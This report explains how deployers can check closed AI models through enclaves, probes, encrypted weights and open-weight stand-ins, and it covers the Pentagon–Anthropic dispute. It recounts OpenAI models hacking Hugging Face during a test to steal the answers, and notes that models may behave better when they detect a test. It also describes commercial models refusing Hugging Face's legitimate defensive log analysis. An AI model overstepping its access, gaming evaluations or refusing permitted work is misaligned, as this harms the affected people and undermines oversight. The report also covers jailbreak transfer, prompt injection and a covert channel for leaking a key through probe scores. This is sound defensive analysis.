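A provider could load a carefully prepared model for the test and then serve the hospital a cheaper one, a risk that is easy to overlook. Attestation alone may not reveal the swap, because it covers the software that starts in the enclave, and the weights usually arrive afterwards as data. To prevent this, the enclave program has to hash the weights as it loads them and include the digest in its signed results. The hospital's everyday service then has to run in an enclave that reports the same digest.

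*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar prototype in which enclaves run benchmarks and publish signed results to a public register. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A hospital could check most of its validated configuration against such a policy. An enclave usually increases a model's running time by well under half, far less than FlashProve's cryptographic proofs do, but the hospital has to trust the hardware.

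An attestation also describes software at the moment it loads. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But they warn that an administrator who can log in remotely could change the code after the enclave has signed its report. Protection against later changes therefore depends mainly on what the approved software allows.

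### The double-blind pilot

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a small trial of enclave-based evaluation in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time. Everyone could see the model's architecture.

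*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the trial as showing that a government body and an AI company can jointly control evaluations of frontier models. That is generous, because the trial did not protect real confidential assets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

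Google took that step in August 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and by then fairly old model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested the model in an enclave on Google's cloud. These outside evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts.

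AVERI used prompts from a reserve set that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The whole model fitted on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies in their own test. According to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises the pilot report by AVERI's Carly Tryens, AVERI reported the results to Google confidentially and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method can work on a commercial model, but not how safe the model is.

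Trask and colleagues' joint technical report discusses the weaknesses more openly than Google's announcement does. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect or check against an approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

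Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied uninspected code and vouched for the enclave. Nothing suggests that it looked at the prompts, but the claim that it couldn't depends on trusting Google at several points. A hospital might accept this, but an army worried about the vendor itself should want another company to host the enclave and an independent party to verify the attestation.

AVERI had black-box access in the pilot. It sent hidden prompts and received replies, but could not inspect the model's internals. Because the prompts were hidden, AVERI could rule out more confidently than usual that Google had trained the model on the questions. But it could not tell from the replies whether the model had recognised a test, or whether its activations contained a warning that was missing from the text. The same kind of enclave could run a probe, but the pilot did not try this.

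Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the work of making legal agreements and reviewing code, which more computing power does not reduce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise identifies a gap between possible and existing secure auditing infrastructure. A hospital that wants an enclave session after every model update would need a standing agreement and reusable code.

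### Reading activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested whether an enclave can also support work on a model's internals. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors and read its activations with vLLM-Lens, the plugin described earlier. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service and has an interest in showing that it performs well.

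The reported overhead of running in the enclave is 33% to 38% with the plugin attached, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. The detailed timings appear to come from a model other than GLM-5.1, because GLM-5.1's overheads are listed separately.

| Setup | Time outside enclave | Time inside enclave | Overhead | GLM-5.1's overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
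| Slow mode, no plugin | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Slow mode, reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Based on these figures, GLM-5.1's overhead was at the bottom of the 33% to 38% range, and the other model's seems to have been at the top.

Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions from the main processor to the graphics processor. Serving software normally records these instructions once, then replays them with a single instruction per token. vLLM-Lens adds Python hooks, small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Replaying a recording would skip the hooks, so the plugin has to turn recording off, and the main processor has to send every instruction separately.

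An enclave encrypts the traffic between the two processors, so overhead grows with traffic, while calculations on the graphics processor still run at nearly full speed. The middle row of the table supports this explanation, because slow mode already had an overhead of 33.1% without the plugin.

These percentages understate how much reading activations this way slows the model. Compared with normal serving outside the enclave, slow mode took about 3.5 times as long outside the enclave and 4.9 times as long inside it. If a letter normally takes ten seconds, the hospital's 300 letters would take about four hours a day in slow mode inside the enclave, which the hospital could manage.

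McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers with hooks in slow mode, but nobody has built this for the plugin. A probe built into the serving software, like the one Alfano and colleagues tested, would avoid much of the problem. The plugin is therefore better suited to occasional audits than to an embedded verifier. As first released, it also worked only with the main stream of activations passed between layers, which is enough for the hospital's probe but not for gradient searches.

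The 5% to 7% overhead for ordinary use also varies with hardware and workload. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% of added delay on an H100 with a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Phala, another enclave company, found losses of 13% to 25% when generating text on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. These chips calculate faster, but the encrypted traffic does not speed up as much, so it takes a larger share of the time. Tinfoil (2026) notes that NVIDIA, in its technical brief for this generation, promises "nearly identical throughput" with encryption on. A deployer should measure the overhead on its own workload before relying on any of these figures.

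### Limits on what may leave

Once an enclave can read activations, someone must decide which results it may release. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a "de facto glass-box" design. Evaluators would request measurements through a standard interface that never returns the raw weights. A separate stage would check and limit everything that leaves the enclave, to prevent gradual extraction of the model. The paper offers three ways to divide trust between the parties, in the hope that more providers will take part.

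According to the paper, enclave hardware is ready for production, but the interface for evaluators is still a design that needs building and testing. Pour Demain's experiment suggests that part of the interface is practical. The paper's proposed system would let evaluators copy activations, steer the model, calculate gradients on inputs and see which parts of the model process each token, with controls on what they can export.

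A cap on the amount of data leaving the enclave is the simplest limit. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per weight takes up 140 GB. The table compares that with the size of the results the hospital might request, using the earlier example of 10,000 answers and 8,192 activations per token.

| Result | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token, one layer | 82 GB | 59% |
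| Activations for the last token of each answer, one layer | 164 MB | 0.12% |
| A trained probe | 16 KB | About a ten-millionth |
| One day's probe scores | 600 bytes | Negligible |

With exports capped at 1 MB a day, copying the weights out would take about 380 years. The hospital could still train its probe inside the enclave, export it and receive daily scores. It could not export the activations, so it would have to run its experiments on them inside the enclave.

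A cap protects small secrets much less well. The key that decrypts the weights may be only 256 bits. If a malicious program in the enclave could read that key, it could hide the key in the last decimal digit of the probe scores. Each digit can carry about 3.3 bits, so 78 scores would be enough, roughly a quarter of the hospital's daily post. Anyone who also had the encrypted weights could then decrypt the whole model. Rounding the scores would slow this down, but reviewing the code and keeping the key out of reach of the part that writes the results would protect it better.

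The hospital also needs protection from the export checks. A provider that can read every result before release may learn what the hospital tested or withhold an embarrassing score. To prevent this, the two sides can agree on the format of the results in advance, for example four counts covering the cancers and harmless cases that the probe did or did not flag. The enclave can then enforce the format automatically and encrypt the counts for the hospital.

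### Encrypted weights on the deployer's own machines

An enclave can also run on a customer's own premises, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic include among the places where a provider could run a model without revealing its weights. The hospital would store the weights in an encrypted file on its own server, and its letters would never leave the building. The provider's key server would release the decryption key only to an enclave running approved software.

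Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to audit the enclave program's source code, and warn against letting one party control the build unchecked. A party that built the program alone could add a way to copy the other's data, whether the hospital's letters or the provider's model weights.

The key server needs protection as well. Keeping it in the provider's cloud account is convenient, but a thief who took over that account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. Running it on the provider's own machine avoids this but requires careful engineering and a secure connection. The key server can also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves. The research organisation RAND effectively requires this arrangement at its two highest security levels, which it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities.

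In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, released a proposed standard for this kind of arrangement. The standard's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a signed file that identifies a model's weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to decrypt them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer." "Custody" here means control over decryption. The hospital would hold a file that it could not read, so it could not inspect or alter the weights.

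Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the public demonstration uses synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The demonstration therefore does not show that this works on real hardware. It released the key when the software matched the manifest and withheld it when the software had changed. All 91 checks in the test suite passed, but they don't cover the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel chips.

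An encrypted copy would help the hospital detect changes by comparing the file's digests, even though it couldn't read the file. The copy might not protect the hospital if the provider withdrew the model. Under the proposed standard, the enclave must regularly renew its permission to run, and if the permission lapses, it must stop answering and erase its key. A provider could therefore retire the model by refusing to renew. A network failure or an expired permission could also stop the hospital's sorting in the middle of a working day. The hospital would want a contract that guarantees renewals for several years, and a grace period long enough to cover an outage.

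Software updates create another difficulty. If the hospital installs a security fix that changes the measured software, the key server will reject the new version until the provider approves it. The protection also depends on how well the software is reviewed before approval. Siddique points out that if approved software can export weights, attestation will not remove that function.

Running the model on site would not by itself give the hospital access to activations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only ordinary answers, not fine-tuning or interpretability. The provider would have to approve software that runs the hospital's probe alongside the model. The hospital could then score every letter without sending the letter or the score to the provider.

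### Physical attacks

Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some enclave protections, for example by attaching equipment between the processor and its memory. Some of these attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations.

A stolen signing key is especially damaging because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature cannot show whether the signing key is still inside the chip. A dishonest customer could use the stolen key to sign a false attestation on an ordinary computer. The provider's key server would accept the attestation and release the decryption key for the weights. Refusing to renew permission later would not help, because the customer would already have a readable copy of the weights.

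These attacks also weaken the assumption that an operator needs the chipmaker's help to break in. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes enclaves as meant for situations in which the hardware's operator has privileged software access to the chip. An operator who can also open the machine and work on it undisturbed is harder to defend against.

Whether the provider or the hospital faces the greater risk depends on who hosts the machine. If it is in the hospital's basement, hospital staff or a burglar could extract the weights, but the hospital can be fairly confident that its enclave's attestations are genuine, as long as it trusts the people with keys to the room. If the machine is in the provider's data centre, the weights are safer, but a dishonest provider could read the letters or forge the attestation of which model it is running.

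Guards, sealed cabinets and inspections would reduce the risk in either place, or a host that both sides trust could hold the machine. RAND calls for enclaves protected against physical attack at its two highest security levels, so a provider that followed this advice would have good reason to keep its strongest models out of customers' buildings. The hospital is more likely to get an older or smaller model on its own server, or the strongest model in an enclave that somebody else guards.

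## Open-weight models as replacements and as stand-ins

A hospital that cannot get a closed model onto its own server can download an open-weight one without asking permission. It could replace the closed model with the open one for sorting letters, and then run any test it likes on the model it relies on. It could instead keep the closed model in service and study the open one as a stand-in. The hospital would then have full access to the stand-in, but would have to work out which findings also apply to the closed model.

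### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events.

The team first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, outside the team's systems.

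*OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to defend.

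The episode gives deployers a good reason to hold weights other than verifying a model's reliability. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, and it benefited from keeping the data in-house. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* (2026) argues that the refusal reflected what the provider could check about the customer, not what the model could do. Proof that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems might have justified a narrow exception. OpenMined has an interest in this conclusion because it develops technology for supplying such proof, but the diagnosis seems right. OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity researchers might also have helped, if Hugging Face had joined before the attack.

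Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. It had little outside evidence on GLM-5.2, which was only a month old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing the model on July 8 but published the results (CAISI, 2026) on July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. Analysts can check a model's account of a break-in against the log, but a hospital that had to replace its letter-sorting model within a week would have no such check until its consultants had read many letters.

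### How far behind open models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days by December 3. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

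The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier in October. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, with four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated attack on a company's network. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

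These gaps matter less to the hospital than they might seem. If validating a model takes six months, every model the hospital uses is at least six months old, and using one that is another three months older may make little difference. The hospital needs to know how often each model mislabels its letters, and it can measure this for both. A six-month delay could do more harm to an army defending its networks against attackers who use the newest models.

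### American tests of Chinese models

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several. The first results in the table come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and the second from CAISI (2026), a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

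| Model and date of results | Ability | Security and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow an attacker's planted instructions, and answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind; 44% on PortBench, against 78% for GPT-5.5 | Not covered |
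| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; 42% on PortBench, against 80% for Claude Mythos Preview | Resisted all public hijacking attacks tried; refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

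By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is only about two months behind. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap was much larger on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. A developer can pick benchmarks that suit its model, and public questions may end up in the training data, so the hospital should give most weight to results on letters that no developer has seen.

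CAISI isn't a neutral party either. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI committed to its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, though, which left it less room to pick unflattering ones. For the GLM-5.2 report, it ran the American models' ability tests with their outer safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap, or none, on some cyber tasks. Hugging Face, for example, found a weaker open model more useful than a closed one that refused to process the log.

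The hijacking results matter to the hospital because a letter could contain text telling the model to label it "urgent". DeepSeek's R1-0528 was very vulnerable to planted instructions. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 resisted the public attacks, though it gave way sooner than closed American models when software tailored attacks to it. A hospital that judged GLM-5.2 by DeepSeek's results, or by its country of origin, would have badly underestimated its resistance to hijacking.

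### What the deployer takes on

Running its own model makes the hospital responsible for the setup. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and chose the 8-bit version, apparently the one that Z.ai serves to its own customers. It used the recommended settings, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. The hospital should start the same way, because setup errors can make a model look worse than it is. On mathematics tests, for example, leaving out Z.ai's suggested prompt lowered scores by 5% to 10%. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results from the copy it tested.

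Open weights come without the provider's filters. OpenMined notes that a hosting provider also maintains the safeguards, watches for abuse, patches dangerous abilities and can be held accountable when something goes wrong, none of which comes with open weights. A hospital that uses a model to sort letters has little use for a filter against weapons questions, but it does need protection against planted instructions and someone to watch how staff use the model.

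UK AISI describes open weights as a dependable base that providers cannot change or withdraw. This solves the hospital's problem of providers retiring models soon after it has validated them. It also means that nobody else will repair the hospital's copy. If doctors elsewhere discover that the model misreads a drug abbreviation, the hospital has to hear about it, find or train a fix, and validate the result. The serving software also needs security updates, any of which can change borderline labels.

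The hospital also has to find out where its weights came from. A signature shows who published a file, but not how they trained the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed as much about its training data as the standard definition of open source requires, though the report also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code. A deployer that wants to search the training data for poisoned examples therefore has few models to choose from, and searching the weights alone can easily miss a backdoor.

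The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint report that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. So the hospital might already be using a Chinese model under another name. They also say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The report is a political document that argues for American alternatives, but losing access is a practical concern, because the hospital could keep a copy it had already downloaded and still be unable to get the next version.

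A model's origin can also affect its answers. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. This would probably not matter for sorting referral letters, but it would matter to a foreign ministry that used the model to summarise the news.

### Learning about a closed model from an open one

If the hospital keeps its closed model and uses an open one only for study, methods and software carry over well. Before taking up the provider's time, the hospital can write and debug its testing code on the open model and roughly estimate how many labelled letters a probe needs. Pour Demain's enclave experiment with GLM-5.1 is a good example because its result depends little on whose model was used. Most of the public research on steering and hidden behaviour also used open-weight models, so anyone who cites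 it to support a claim about a closed model is already relying on a stand-in.

Measurements carry over much less well. An open model's error rate on the hospital's letters doesn't reveal the closed model's rate, even if the two have similar benchmark scores. The same goes for calibration, which can differ widely between equally accurate models. Suppose the open model is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.95, so the hospital corrects 0.95 to 0.90. If the closed model is right 98% of the time when it reports 0.95, applying the same correction to it would increase its calibration error from three percentage points to eight.

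A backdoor search that finds nothing in the open model provides almost no evidence about whether the closed model has a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor in a particular model, and the closed model may have had different training data, staff and adversaries.

### Carrying a probe from one model to another

The earlier probe, w = (2, −1), gave the average urgent letter, with activations (3, 1), a score of 5 and the average routine letter, (1, 2), a score of 0. A second model might represent the same information with the two numbers swapped, so that urgent letters average (1, 3) and routine ones (2, 1). The old probe would then give urgent letters an average score of −1 and routine letters 3, reversing their order. Real models differ across thousands of dimensions, and often have different numbers of dimensions.

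Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that two models can arrange their activations differently even when the activations have the same number of dimensions, so a probe trained on one model can't simply be reused on the other.

One remedy is to run the same texts through both models and find the rotation R (reflections are also allowed) that best lines up their activations:

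minimise Σ_i ‖R a_i − b_i‖²

Here a_i and b_i are the two models' activations for text i, with each model's average subtracted. The texts need no labels. In the toy example, R swaps the two numbers, so the converted probe is Rw = (−1, 2), which again scores urgent letters 5 and routine letters 0.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested this method on 30 pairings of six open-weight models, using 600 ordinary sentences to find each rotation, and scored the probes by AUROC.

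| What the probe detects | Trained on the model itself | Carried over from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests among harmless ones that sound alarming | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to please the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| The same, with a probe fitted by logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The first two properties belong to the text, and any capable model has to represent them. Changing an answer to please the user depends on the particular model, and the two models often did it on different prompts. Their agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for urgent letters might therefore carry over well from one model to the other, but a probe that detects the model's own mistakes probably would not, because the two models make different mistakes.

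Bakker and Louizos describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred shared reference texts, called anchors. A probe that reads these angles can run on any model that has processed the same anchors. On average, probes moved to another model this way kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, which would turn 0.90 into 0.84 or better. For probes that predicted the correct answer to two-choice questions, AUROC barely changed on a general knowledge test (0.962 to 0.959) but fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe on the second model could easily detect the property, so the hospital would need labelled examples from the closed model to know whether the transfer had worked.

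Both methods need activations from both models, so neither works with a closed model that returns only text. If the provider supplies activations, the hospital should usually train a new probe rather than transfer one. Alpman and Altun found that a transferred probe did about as well as one trained on between four and 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task. The hospital has thousands of labelled letters. They also found that a threshold set on harmless text of a different kind caused extra false alarms, so the hospital would need to reset it on its own letters.

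Transfer could still help if the hospital is not allowed to share its letters or labels. The hospital could train the probe on an open model in its own building and send the provider only the finished probe and the open model's activations for the 600 ordinary sentences. The provider could then calculate the rotation and run the converted probe. At 8,192 two-byte values per sentence, the activations would take up about 10 MB. The probe could reveal a little about the letters used to train it, but far less than the letters themselves would. The provider would still process the live letters, as it already does.

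### Attacks found on a stand-in

Attacks carry over unpredictably from one model to another. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that success on a second model depends on how strong the attack was on the first and how similarly the two models represent text. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked 61% of the time on a newer Qwen model and 24% of the time on one Llama model. They did worst on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

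The hospital can use a failure on the stand-in as a lead. If a sentence hidden in a letter makes the open model change its label, the hospital can, with the provider's permission, put the same sentence in a test letter and send it to the closed model through the ordinary interface. If the open model's label doesn't change, the hospital learns very little about the closed model.

### Open models from the same developer

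An open model from the closed model's own developer seems the most promising stand-in, since the two may share training data and methods. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) relied on this assumption when it chose open models from two Chinese developers as stand-ins for their closed models. The *JailBound* figures weakly support the assumption. The attacks worked on average 48% of the time on ten other Qwen models and 35% on four Llama models, but the results for the two families overlapped a lot.

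The evidence is better when one model descends directly from another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports tests on four base models and two successors of each, which developers made by training the base model further. This training turned the direction that separates unsafe from safe requests by 17° to 35°. Directions 35° apart are still fairly similar, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart. The original probes still worked without conversion, and their AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across two sets of prompts.

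Even a model from the same family isn't always an adequate stand-in. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a small Pythia model to one about twice its size. Most worked reasonably well, but those for programming code and for identifying languages needed retraining.

A developer's open and closed models may share no weights, so the hospital should ask the provider whether its closed model descends from a published one. If the House committees are right about renamed models, many products that companies sell as their own may descend from published models. Such a supplier could give the hospital an unusually good stand-in by naming the original. The hospital could train a probe on the public weights, and the supplier could run the same probe on its product. The hospital would still need to use its own letters to measure the product's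 error rate and set the probe's threshold, because the supplier's further training could have changed both.

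## Holding the weights on site in defence and nuclear laboratories

A few deployers already run closed models on machines that the developer doesn't control. The best-documented cases are in the US government and involve data too secret to send to a commercial service. They help show what a deployer gains from having a copy on site and what it may still lack.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, agreed with OpenAI to install reasoning models on its own supercomputer, Venado, and then moved Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that in August 2025 the machine was running o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, the company planned the deployment with Microsoft, and researchers from Los Alamos,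 Lawrence Livermore and Sandia were to share the machine.

Processors have to load a model's weights to run it, so there must be a copy of o3's weights on Venado, but people at the laboratory may not be able to read them. The laboratory might have an ordinary file that its administrators can copy, fine-tune and study, or an encrypted file that opens only inside software OpenAI has approved. A physicist using the model would get the same answers either way.

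The machine's location also doesn't determine who decides when a newer model replaces o3, or whether laboratory staff may record activations. Los Alamos is a precedent for running a closed model on the customer's hardware, but a hospital that cited it as a precedent for inspecting weights would still need to show that the laboratory's staff may inspect them.

### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

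The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a second case in more detail. Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users. The Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, has used it since March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Much of the court's account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, and the government offered no evidence against it.

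After Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it can't see the prompts, alter the deployed copy or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software that produces them can't block an answer. The deployed copy doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and then approves or rejects.

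In these tests, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with those of baseline models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. This is black-box testing, much like the hospital's, even though a copy of the weights is on systems that Anthropic can't reach. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained of having to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The court found no support for the claim of control, though the model was a black box to its testers.

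### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

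On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them up to six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation.

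Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, by which he meant permission to use them. Evaluators who ask for full access usually mean the ability to examine a model's internals, so a deployer negotiating a contract should specify which it wants.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon made two designations under different laws, so the company had to challenge them in separate courts. The law at issue in California concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other, a 2018 law, covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

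The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. It also found that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI, and that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises this reading of the law in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under this reading,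 a contractor can become a risk by enforcing restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion carried out by deception.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

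### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

The two sides argued about three different ways in which Anthropic might affect the model.

| Alleged risk | Pentagon's position | Anthropic's position | Court's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic interferes during an operation | It could disable Claude or alter its behaviour | It cannot reach a deployed copy | California: no evidence supported the claim, and the Pentagon no longer defended it |
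| Anthropic hides a change in a new version | It could secretly alter the model in advance | The Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it | California: no evidence that the tests would miss such a change |
| Claude refuses a task because of its training | Claude might not perform as needed | A 2025 case involved a commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix it | D.C. Circuit: such restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once |

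On-site deployment largely answers the first allegation. If Anthropic has no connection to the Pentagon's copy, it can't switch that copy off in the middle of a battle. Customers of an ordinary hosted service don't have this protection.

The second allegation had more merit than the Pentagon showed. The California court noted that the official record contained no explanation of why testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Testing might well fail, because prompts can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

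The Pentagon conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that appeals judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. If opacity is the problem, replacing Claude with another closed model won't solve it. The Pentagon would do better to require deeper testing from all its suppliers.

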